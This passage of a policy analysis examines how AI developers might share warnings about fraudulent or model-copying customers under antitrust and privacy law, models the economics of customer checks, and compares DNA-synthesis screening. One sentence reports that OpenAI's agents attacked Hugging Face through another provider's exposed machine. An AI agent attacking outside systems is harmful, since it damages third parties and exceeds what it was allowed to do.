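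This works because the order of the two secrets makes no difference:

(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

An entry on both lists therefore ends up as the same number. Suppose the prime is 23, Alder's secret is 3 and Birch's is 5. Alder suspects servers P and Q, while Birch suspects Q and R.

| Server | Whose list | Starting number | After that firm's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Alder | 4 | 18 | 3 |
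| Q | Alder | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Q | Birch | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| R | Birch | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Only 6 appears on both final lists, so the firms learn that they both suspect Q. Alder never sees R's starting number. Alder could easily guess Birch's secret with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on curves. No ordinary computer can recover the secrets in those systems in a reasonable time.

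The method has weaknesses that better mathematics won't fix. Birch could add addresses it doesn't suspect, such as a large company's, to find out whether Alder suspects that company. The firms can make this harder by limiting the length of the lists and letting an outsider audit them. They should also compare only suspects, because comparing full customer lists would show each firm which customers it shares with its rival. A match doesn't prove guilt, since both firms may have made the same mistake. The Forum's published descriptions don't say whether its members use this method.

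### What competition law forbids

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition. If the challenger shows this, the firms must show that the agreement has a legitimate benefit. The challenger can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

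Alder's warning should be lawful under this analysis. It contains nothing about prices or sales, so any harm to competition is hard to identify, and it helps Birch stop fraud. If Alder had also sent names and purchases, a challenger could point out that the warning would have worked without them.

An exchange between rivals carries more legal risk when it covers what customers buy and how much they pay. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, a company that collected and distributed data from meat processors. The department had alleged that the data enabled producers to raise prices and cut output. Calling an exchange a security programme would not protect AI developers that shared their biggest customers' names, spending and discounts.

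Jointly refusing to serve someone is also risky. Courts sometimes condemn such boycotts outright, especially when the firms involved control something the excluded company needs to compete. A start-up could argue that it was in this position if six leading AI companies agreed to refuse it. If each company refused separately after its own investigation, there would be no agreement to challenge, although a court might still infer one from the timing of the refusals or from emails. This is the legal reason for leaving Alder's plans out of the warning.

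The US Supreme Court's 1925 decision in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* supports this approach. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and, if the price rose, took the surplus for other work. The manufacturers began telling each other about these contracts and about which customers were late in paying. The Court held that sharing information to prevent such fraud was lawful. It also noted that the government had not proved any agreement about how the manufacturers would treat late payers.

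Later courts have looked closely at the facts of each exchange, so the case doesn't guarantee that every anti-fraud scheme is legal. Some enforcers want to keep this case-by-case approach. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose special exceptions for particular industries. They would allow a restriction in a legitimate collaboration only if it is reasonably necessary to the collaboration's purpose. Under that test, a promise to keep warnings confidential would probably be allowed, but a promise to ban everyone named in a warning would not, because firms can exchange warnings without agreeing to a ban.

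### Protection for cybersecurity sharing

Companies had similar worries when they began exchanging information about hackers. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued a joint statement saying that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as malware signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this assurance did not cover information about prices, output, customers or strategy.

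The statement describes how the two agencies intend to use their own powers. A court may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it, and states and private companies can still sue.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with one another, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. It also requires them to remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

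Two limits in the Act matter for AI developers. It doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of prices or customer lists, so the riskiest conduct gets no protection. It also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Using a stolen API key is clearly a cybersecurity threat, but someone who buys a normal subscription and trains a model on the answers may only have broken the terms, and a lawyer could reasonably doubt that the Act covers a warning about it. Cases involving false names or business contracts fall somewhere in between.

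The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December. This was the latest in a series of short extensions:

| Date | What happened to the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ended and the Act lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second, brief lapse, a new law extended it to 30 September 2026 |
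| September 2026 | A temporary spending law extended it to 11 December 2026 |

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies can keep exchanging warnings during a lapse, but their lawyers then have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. A lasting scheme should therefore be lawful without the Act.

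### Requests for clearer guidance

Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the agencies had called the guidelines, written in 2000, no longer reliable. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines.

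In spring 2026, the Law Reform Institute asked the two agencies to confirm, in a statement like the one from 2014, that narrow cooperation against distillation and other AI security risks is lawful. It would then like Congress to enact an exemption. In the Just Security article, a member of the institute's staff argues that such sharing is probably legal already, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the agencies say so. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to stop competition law from deterring this kind of work.

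Neither agency appears to have answered the institute publicly. The closest thing to an answer came on 17 September 2026, when Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He also said no leading developer had asked to meet his office about it, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

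That is odd if legal doubts are holding the companies back. A company can already use a procedure called business review to describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The companies may have preferred to work through Congress or the Forum, or the doubts may have been less of an obstacle than the unnamed sources suggested in April.

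A separate argument about slowing down AI development has since drawn more attention than the narrow request. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a limited antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety and coordinate a slower pace. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

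Ferguson's remark gives a developer little guidance on sharing a suspicious network address. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output, which is a central concern of competition law. Alder's warning doesn't restrict anyone's output. But if companies request a single exemption for both slowdown agreements and warnings like Alder's, they make it easier to refuse an exemption for the warnings, which are harmless. Whether existing law was enough was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate it.

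### Limits in the European Union

American guidance doesn't protect a company whose conduct affects competition in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share and restrict no more than necessary. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

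The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat prices, customers, costs and future plans as commercially sensitive. A single disclosure by one company can violate competition law, and passing the information through an industry body doesn't make it lawful. A developer that sends its customer list to the Forum could therefore be breaking the law even if no rival sends anything back. European cybersecurity law encourages companies to exchange technical indicators, but they must still obey competition and privacy law. It contains no exemption like the one in the American Act.

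Privacy law restricts even the technical part of a warning. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a network address counts as personal data if the company holding it has a realistic way of linking it to a person. The company then needs a legal ground for sharing it, which can be a legitimate interest in preventing fraud or protecting networks. It must share no more than it needs to and weigh that interest against the customer's. Scrambling the data doesn't necessarily avoid these rules, because matching is meant to let Birch find the customer in its own records.

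The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing a hobbyist's chatbot account may not be serious enough, but cutting off a freelance programmer from the tool she works with might be. Review by a person who can overturn the decision would reduce this risk. Lists of named people whom a company accuses of fraud are especially difficult because the GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences. A list of servers is safer, and a company should delete it when it is no longer useful.

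### When vetting serves the seller

A company can also use customer checks for commercial purposes. One example is a dispute over Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, though it concerns one supplier and its partners rather than an agreement between rivals.

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a programme to help smaller cloud companies finance data centres. It promised to rent their chips itself if they couldn't find enough customers, which made it easier for them to borrow. In return, Nvidia would take part of the rental revenue, reportedly 50% above a certain threshold (The Indian Express, *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*). Nvidia disclosed in August that it had made $36 billion of such commitments.

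A *Wall Street Journal* report of 27 August, based on unnamed sources, said that Nvidia had told some of these companies to rent the chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia had also indicated that it preferred data centres to serve several small AI companies rather than one large customer. Some cloud companies had objected that they should choose their own customers. The report, carried by Mint as *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*, also said that some Nvidia employees worried the programme would attract the attention of competition authorities, and that Nvidia had paused some of the deals.

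Nvidia disputes the pause. A spokesperson said the programme was "still in place" and continued to evolve because of high demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that the *Journal* had not claimed Nvidia had abandoned the whole programme, so the statement could be true even if some deals were paused. The statement also doesn't address whether Nvidia insisted on approving customers.

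Nvidia has legitimate reasons to care who rents the chips. It has to pay if a tenant goes bankrupt and nobody replaces it, and export rules may require it to know who the tenants are. But these reasons don't easily explain a preference for small customers, because ten small companies are more work to vet than one large one, and start-ups are often less likely to pay their bills. Nvidia might want to avoid relying on one tenant, or to keep its largest customers, some of which design competing chips, from becoming more powerful. The public evidence doesn't show which of these motives it has.

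US courts usually judge a supplier's limits on its buyers' customers by the rule of reason, and Nvidia's market share would count against Nvidia. If Nvidia demanded the right to approve a cloud company's customers, the company could ask for the approval criteria in writing and for a reason each time Nvidia rejects someone. A hidden owner or a forged document would be a security reason. If Nvidia's only objection is that the customer is too big, the cloud company has good reason to suspect a commercial motive.

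## Who pays for the checks and who benefits

Alder paid for the investigation that led Birch to close eighteen false accounts. Birch's gain is a spillover benefit, the part of a check's benefit that goes to anyone other than the firm that pays for it. Large spillover benefits are good for the industry as a whole, but they give each firm a reason to leave the checks to others.

### Six firms and one check

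Suppose six firms sell similar models, and each decides every year whether to check its customers thoroughly. The check costs a firm $6 million. It saves that firm $4 million in fraud and copying, and saves each of the other five $3 million, because fraudsters have fewer accounts to work with. (These numbers are invented.) One firm's check is worth $19 million to the group, about three times its cost. But a firm that checks alone spends $6 million to save $4 million, so it loses $2 million.

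If all six firms check, each saves $4 million through its own check and $15 million through the others', for a net gain of $13 million after the $6 million cost of checking. If one firm stops while the rest continue, it avoids that cost and still gains the $15 million. Stopping leaves a firm $2 million better off whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If each firm thinks only about the current year, none of them checks and they all miss out on the $13 million gain.

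Firms that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose. Suppose each firm keeps checking as long as all the others do, and stops for good if anyone lapses. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next year's money compared with this year's. If it keeps checking, its gains are worth

13 + 13δ + 13δ² + … = 13 ÷ (1 − δ)

If the firm stops checking, it gains 15 this year and nothing afterwards. Checking is at least as good when 13 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 15, so δ must be at least 2/15, or about 0.13. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91, well above that minimum. It would keep checking even if the others needed twenty years to notice a lapse, provided it was sure that they would eventually notice and that the arrangement would last that long.

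In practice, other firms may never notice when one firm's checks are weaker. Two firms can both claim to verify their customers even if one telephones each company and the other only glances at a scanned document. Members of the Frontier Model Forum haven't promised each other that they will verify customers at all.

The threat to stop checking if another firm lapses is also hard to believe. If one firm lapses and the other five keep checking, each of the five still gains $10 million a year. If they stopped too, they would lose that gain and let in fraudsters whom everybody wants to keep out. A firm that expects its rivals to reason this way can lapse safely, even after another firm has done so.

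| Firms still checking | Yearly gain to each of them ($ million) | Yearly gain to each firm that doesn't check ($ million) | Lowest δ at which none of them wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | – | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.67 |

The last column assumes that the remaining firms would all stop checking if one more left the group. Even two firms do better by checking together than if nobody checks, so the arrangement can survive one defection. But outsiders always do better than members, and the members need more patience as the group shrinks.

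Anthropic has taken a similar position on slowing down AI development. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### When a rival's lapse spoils a firm's own check

In the six-firm example, a firm's check saves it $4 million whether or not the other firms check. But a rival's carelessness sometimes makes the check less valuable. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a computer that a customer of Modal had left open, so stricter sign-up at Hugging Face would not have closed that route.

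Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled this problem using airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. In their model, a firm that does not check its customers suffers a loss L through them with probability p, and passes on a loss of the same size to the other firm with probability q. The model assumes that a second incident adds no further damage. This assumption fits copying fairly well, since a developer can't lose the same secret twice, but it fits unpaid bills badly.

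Take p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = $100 million and a check that costs $17 million. Each firm's expected cost, in millions of dollars, depends on what both firms do:

| | The other firm checks | The other firm doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| This firm doesn't check | 20 | 20 + (0.8 × 30) = 44 |

Checking saves a firm $3 million if the other firm also checks, but costs it $3 million more than doing nothing if the other firm doesn't. When the other firm checks, the check prevents an expected loss of pL, or $20 million. When the other firm doesn't, there is a 30% chance that the loss would happen anyway, so the check prevents only p(1 − q)L, or $14 million. A firm would always buy a check costing less than $14 million and never buy one costing more than $20 million. Between those prices, it does what it expects the other firm to do. It is therefore stable for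 both firms to check or for neither to check, although the second outcome costs each firm $27 million more.

This problem is much easier to solve than the six-firm one. Once both firms check, neither gains by stopping, so each only needs to trust that the other will keep checking, and punishments are unnecessary. Anyone designing a scheme could start by asking a reluctant firm whether it would check if it knew that all its rivals did. If so, an audited promise may be enough, but otherwise somebody has to penalize lapses.

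The number of careless firms also matters. For airlines, Kunreuther and Heal find that the danger from others does not grow with their number, because a bomb explodes only once and each airline is less likely to receive it. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so each unprotected machine increases the danger to the rest. Abuse of AI services is often more like the virus, since one person with false papers can use them at many providers. On that assumption, the value of a firm's own check in a group of six falls quickly:

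| Careless firms among the other five | Value of a firm's own check ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 |

At a cost of $17 million, a firm checks only if all five of the others do. If the cost falls to $9 million, three firms that commit to checking will lead the other three to check too, because a fourth firm then faces only two firms that don't check, and its own check is worth $9.8 million. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition and show that it is also the cheapest. Cheaper checks therefore reduce both what each firm pays and how many firms have to commit first.

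### When one lax provider is enough

If five providers refuse an abuser, the abuser can try a sixth, just as a customer refused by one company that makes DNA to order can try another. Whether the sixth provider undoes the others' work depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Under the first, efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful party provides, as with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts.

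Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule reduces the shortfall in protection, because a party that does too little loses protection itself and can't rely on the others' work. The shortfall is worst under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to do the job. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people play these games in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

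This is less reassuring when the parties differ as much as a developer with a valuable model and a small website that resells it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that under the weakest-link rule, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection. Adding parties tends to lower that level, since a newcomer may have even less to gain relative to its costs.

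Which rule applies depends on what the abuser wants. Someone looking for a single dangerous answer needs only one provider that will give it, which makes this a weakest-link problem. A company training a large model might need 32,000 chips, more than a small careless cloud has, so checks at the big clouds still hinder it. A copier falls somewhere in between. It could collect millions of answers through one lax cloud that sells the best models without limits, but if that cloud sells only older models or runs out of capacity, the copier still has to get past the stricter firms.

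Tracing a fraud network is closest to the best-shot case, because one thorough investigation can produce a warning that every provider uses. If Hirshleifer is right, firms will underfund investigations more than sign-up checks. A scheme with little money should probably fund investigators first.

Varian also considers parties that act in turn and can see each other's choices. Under the weakest-link rule, they reach the highest level that the least motivated party will accept. Where efforts add up, taking turns never improves the result and may worsen it, because a party that cares a lot can move first, do nothing and leave the work to one that cares less and will do less. A scheme might therefore ask developers to publish their minimum sign-up standards early for others to match. For finding copiers, it might ask the firms that care least about copying to set their budgets before the developers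 do, so that the developers have to make up the rest.

### What each party gains

Developers benefit directly from stopping others from copying their models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence, based on the company's own figures, that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the reduction to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

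A defence like this may do little for other developers. A copier who gets less from Claude can turn to another company's model, just as a thief who sees a steering lock may take the next car. Kunreuther and Heal mention research on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it also protects owners who never bought one, and car owners buy too few of them. Checks that expose a reseller's accounts across several companies are more like LoJack. A developer acting in its own interest would probably spend too much on defences that divert copiers to other companies and too little on checks that protect those companies too.

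Developers gain less from protecting the public. If somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and business. But people may never learn which model an attacker used, and some of the damage to reputation would fall on the whole industry.

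Companies lose revenue from every customer they turn away. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic lists possible legal requirements for access controls among the things that could shrink its market. Refusing doubtful customers is harder when business is slow. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss after its first profitable quarter.

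Cloud providers have the most mixed motives. Anthropic received 48% of its revenue through Google, Amazon and Microsoft's clouds in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Bloomberg's account of its October filing (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). The providers bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. In the filing, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

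Sales through the three clouds made up about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in total revenue. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, including the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the three clouds received all of that increase, and Anthropic counts the full price as its revenue, they kept roughly a third of what customers paid.

Consider a suspicious customer who spends $1 million on Claude through Amazon, and suppose that Amazon keeps $300,000. Bloomberg calculates that Amazon has an economic stake of about 9% in Anthropic, so it bears about 9% of any loss to Anthropic's shareholders. Leaving aside the cost of serving the customer:

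- Anthropic gains from refusing the customer if it expects the copying to cost more than $700,000.
- Amazon gains from refusing only if it expects the copying to cost Anthropic more than about $3.3 million, because 9% of $3.3 million is $300,000.

Between those amounts, Anthropic would want the customer gone and Amazon would make money by keeping it. The gap would be wider at a cloud with a smaller stake. This leaves out Amazon's reputation and its fees from future sales of Claude, which both give it more reason to be careful. Amazon's stake is also substantial. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from this investment than from its advertising business.

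The clouds also sell Anthropic computing power, so they want Claude to be popular, but they sell models of their own too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports Anthropic's warning that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. A copied Claude might hurt those models too, which would give the clouds another reason to prevent copying. A small aggregator with no models and no shares has only its fee to consider.

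Covert resellers profit from evading the checks. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that their revenue rises with the amount of access they sell, and that the consequences of being caught have been trivial. No plan for sharing costs or warnings will persuade them to cooperate. Stricter checks can even help resellers that still get through, since they have fewer competitors and can charge more.

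Honest customers also bear some of the burden, because they have to hand over documents and wait for approval. The checks give them some protection against stolen accounts, but nobody asks them whether that protection is worth the effort and delay.

### Comparing the remedies

In the six-firm example, a firm is $2 million a year better off if it doesn't check, so a remedy has to be worth more than that to the firm.

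| Remedy | What would make a firm check | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint checking service | A cost per firm below $4 million | Firms that don't join |
| Warnings only for contributors | Warnings worth more than $2 million a year to the firm | Firms that don't care about the warnings |
| Contract terms | Payments or penalties above $2 million | Providers with no contract with the developer |
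| Liability | Expected damages above $2 million | Firms without money, and firms whose part in the harm nobody can prove |
| Purchasing rules | More than $2 million of extra profit from buyers who insist on checks | Firms that don't sell to those buyers |
| Legal minimum | An expected fine above $2 million | Firms beyond the government's reach |

A fund to share the cost of checks works only if something else makes firms join. Suppose each member pays $2.5 million into the fund, which then pays $2.5 million to every member that passes an audit. A member that skipped the check would lose more than it saved. But a firm that never joined would still gain $15 million from the others' checks, compared with $13 million as a member.

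A joint service that makes the checks cheaper is more promising. Many customers buy from several providers, which all ask for the same ownership records. If one independent verifier examined the records once and issued a certificate that every provider accepted, the cost per firm might fall from $6 million to $3 million. Each firm would then gain by checking even if the others did not, so the checks would no longer depend on promises or threats. However, if the verifier missed a forged document, all six firms would accept the resulting certificate.

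A threat to withhold warnings from firms that don't contribute is more believable than a threat to stop all checks, because members lose little by carrying it out. It works if warnings account for more than $2 million of the $15 million that a firm gets from the others. They may not, since a firm benefits when another firm closes a reseller's accounts, even if nobody tells it. Contributions are also hard to measure. If the Forum counted all warnings, members could send trivial ones, so it would do better to count only those that another member had confirmed with its own evidence. A provider that stops receiving warnings will also probably catch fewer abusers, which is a poor result if its checks are already the weakest.

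Contracts can address cloud providers' mixed motives. A developer could require a provider to return its fee on any fraudulent account, which would remove the provider's $300,000 incentive to ignore fraud. The developer could also pay the provider for investigations that mainly benefit the developer. Such terms would help with customers whom the developer's own checks don't cover, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that customer verification varies with how customers get access.

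But a developer may have trouble getting these terms. Anthropic depends on the cloud providers for nearly half its sales and has told investors that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow. Mint reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. So neither company can easily make the other check more carefully, and the best time to agree on terms was before Anthropic signed.

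Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require bag screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. If all the large AI developers jointly refused to use a cloud provider that is careless about checks, that might be an illegal boycott. A single developer can require checks in its own contracts with cloud providers with much less legal risk.

Liability would make careless firms pay for the harm they pass on. In the two-firm example, a firm responsible for both its own losses and the other's would buy any check that cost less than (p + q)L, or $50 million. But someone would have to prove where the harm came from. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had passed through several airports, and investigators took many months to trace it. Someone who copied a model by collecting its answers through three clouds and a dozen resellers would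 be at least as hard to trace, and each cloud provider or reseller could blame the others.

Varian also points out that if the law compensates a victim in full for every failure, the victim has no reason to take care itself. This does no harm if the other party can prevent the failure alone, but in a weakest-link case both parties have to be careful. He therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it fell short of a defined standard of care. IAPS wants NIST to set minimum defences against distillation for the whole industry, and a court could use those as the standard when judging whether a provider had been negligent.

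Insurance could support such a standard, depending on which firms the insurer covers. In the example with a $17 million check, an insurer that covered only one firm would expect the check to save it $14 million while the other firm remained careless, so it would not offer a large enough discount to pay for the check. An insurer that covered both firms could require both to check and give each a discount of up to $20 million. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer must also be able to see whether its customers are careful, or insurance will make them less careful.

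Purchasing rules are quick to introduce, because a large buyer such as a government department can put verification standards in its contracts. They affect firms that want those contracts, which are often the firms that already check. Buyers can also use their power for other purposes. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. A company might reasonably fear that a buyer would use a rule about customer checks against it in an unrelated dispute.

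A legal minimum is the only remedy on the list that binds firms with no interest in cooperating. Kunreuther and Heal consider regulation justified when all firms would be better off checking but each holds back because it expects the others to hold back. Enforcement still costs money. If inspectors catch one lapse in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million to outweigh the $2 million a firm saves by not checking. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that private inspectors could do much of this work, and Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, argue for combining regulation with insurance. Firms tend to do only what a legal minimum requires, though, so a minimum suits sign-up checks better than investigations, which depend on initiative.

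Fee terms and a joint verifier look like the best place to start for developers and clouds that already have contracts, because neither depends on anyone threatening to stop checking. These measures won't cover a careless provider that sells open models on its own chips. Only a law could require such a provider to check its customers, and it would apply only in countries that pass it.

### The case for leaving firms alone

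Developers may benefit enough from the checks to pay for them voluntarily. By its own figures, Anthropic cut copying by 90% or more without a legal requirement or a pact with its rivals. Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that people free-ride less than simple theory predicts. If a check saved each of the six firms $7 million instead of $4 million, every firm would buy it for its own savings, even without counting the spillover benefit.

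This is a good argument against forcing firms to do things they already do, but it is less convincing against requiring further checks. Once a firm has bought every check that pays for itself, it may consider another that costs $6 million, saves it $4 million and saves others $15 million. The original problem then returns, because the firm would lose $2 million on a check that is worthwhile overall. The argument also applies mainly to copying, where the developer is the victim, and much less to attacks on hospitals or to clouds that earn fees from the customers being checked.

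The more serious objection is that such schemes may protect the large companies already in the market. A $6 million check would have cost Anthropic about 0.04% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, while a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 30% of it. If the large companies also write the standards and decide who receives warnings, they can keep smaller competitors out without discussing prices.

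Some of the $19 million in savings in the six-firm example might be unpaid bills and stolen computing time, which are real losses. The rest might be profit that the six firms keep because nobody can sell a cheap copy of their models. That profit comes from customers, who would have preferred the cheaper copy. A scheme could therefore be worth $13 million a year to each member and still leave the public worse off, unless the danger from the copies would have outweighed the benefit of lower prices. Anyone who judges such a scheme by its members' savings should ask for the two amounts separately.

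A scheme can reduce the harm to competition by publishing its criteria, admitting any firm that meets them and letting rejected customers appeal. Exempting small firms is more difficult. An exemption based on revenue would give abusers a way to avoid the checks, because a small reseller can sell the same model as a large one. It would be safer to base the duty on what a firm sells, so that a start-up offering a weak model has less to do than one reselling the most capable models. The developer could pay for the reseller's checks, since it benefits from them, but the reseller might then have to show its customer list to a company that wants to sell to the same customers.

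## What voluntary screening achieved in other industries

For about twenty years, companies that make DNA to order have faced much the same choice as the six firms in the invented example. A laboratory sends a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the DNA and posts it back. Almost all orders are for ordinary research, but the sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, and in 2002 microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by employees of Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA-security projects, puts the cost at $300,000 then and under $1,000 for the materials now. A supplier pays to check its orders, but nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company who avoid catching a disease.

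### The gene makers' protocol

In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol. Each member compares the complete sequence of every order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one international database, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members also check the customer. An order containing part of a regulated pathogen may go only to a verified laboratory doing legitimate research, and never to a distributor or reseller, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. AI developers have no common rule like that, and many routinely sell through resellers. The rest of the protocol covers keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and obeying the law.

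The consortium had 23 members by 2022. Before joining, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that retesting is not required.

IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, so the consortium's 23 members would be about one company in nine. The consortium is often credited with about 80% of the market, but that figure dates from its launch in 2009, when the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders produced 80% of all synthesised genes. The industry has since grown and spread. For someone looking for a supplier that doesn't screen, the number of companies matters more than their output.

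Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more, because somebody has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check costs 7% to 20% as much as a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

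Even a small screening cost matters when competitors avoid it. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and that suppliers who skip it may win those orders. His company belongs to the group that wants regulation, which would also raise its competitors' costs. But IFP gives the same explanation, and adds that suppliers see little risk to themselves because nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA.

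### Testing the suppliers

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by placing lightly disguised orders for genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the material. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the team received everything needed to recreate the virus, as well as the toxin ricin.

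DC Journal reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the sample shipped, which implies that 24 of the 25 non-members did too. With so few companies, the difference between 92% and 96% is not meaningful, so the test offers no evidence that members screened better than non-members. It did not measure how suppliers treat undisguised orders, which members may well stop, and critics have disputed the method. Still, the members had promised to follow a protocol, and the test directly measured how much protection that promise gave against someone making a modest effort to evade screening.

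Later tests are harder to judge. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes a series planned for 2024 and 2025 that would vary both the customers and the sequences. IFP's authors worked on one unpublished study with EBRC and reviewed the evidence from two others, and they say all three found screening across the industry inadequate. The researchers withheld the results to avoid revealing weaknesses. That is a good reason, but outsiders have to rely on people whose employer campaigns for mandatory screening and paid for some of the testing.

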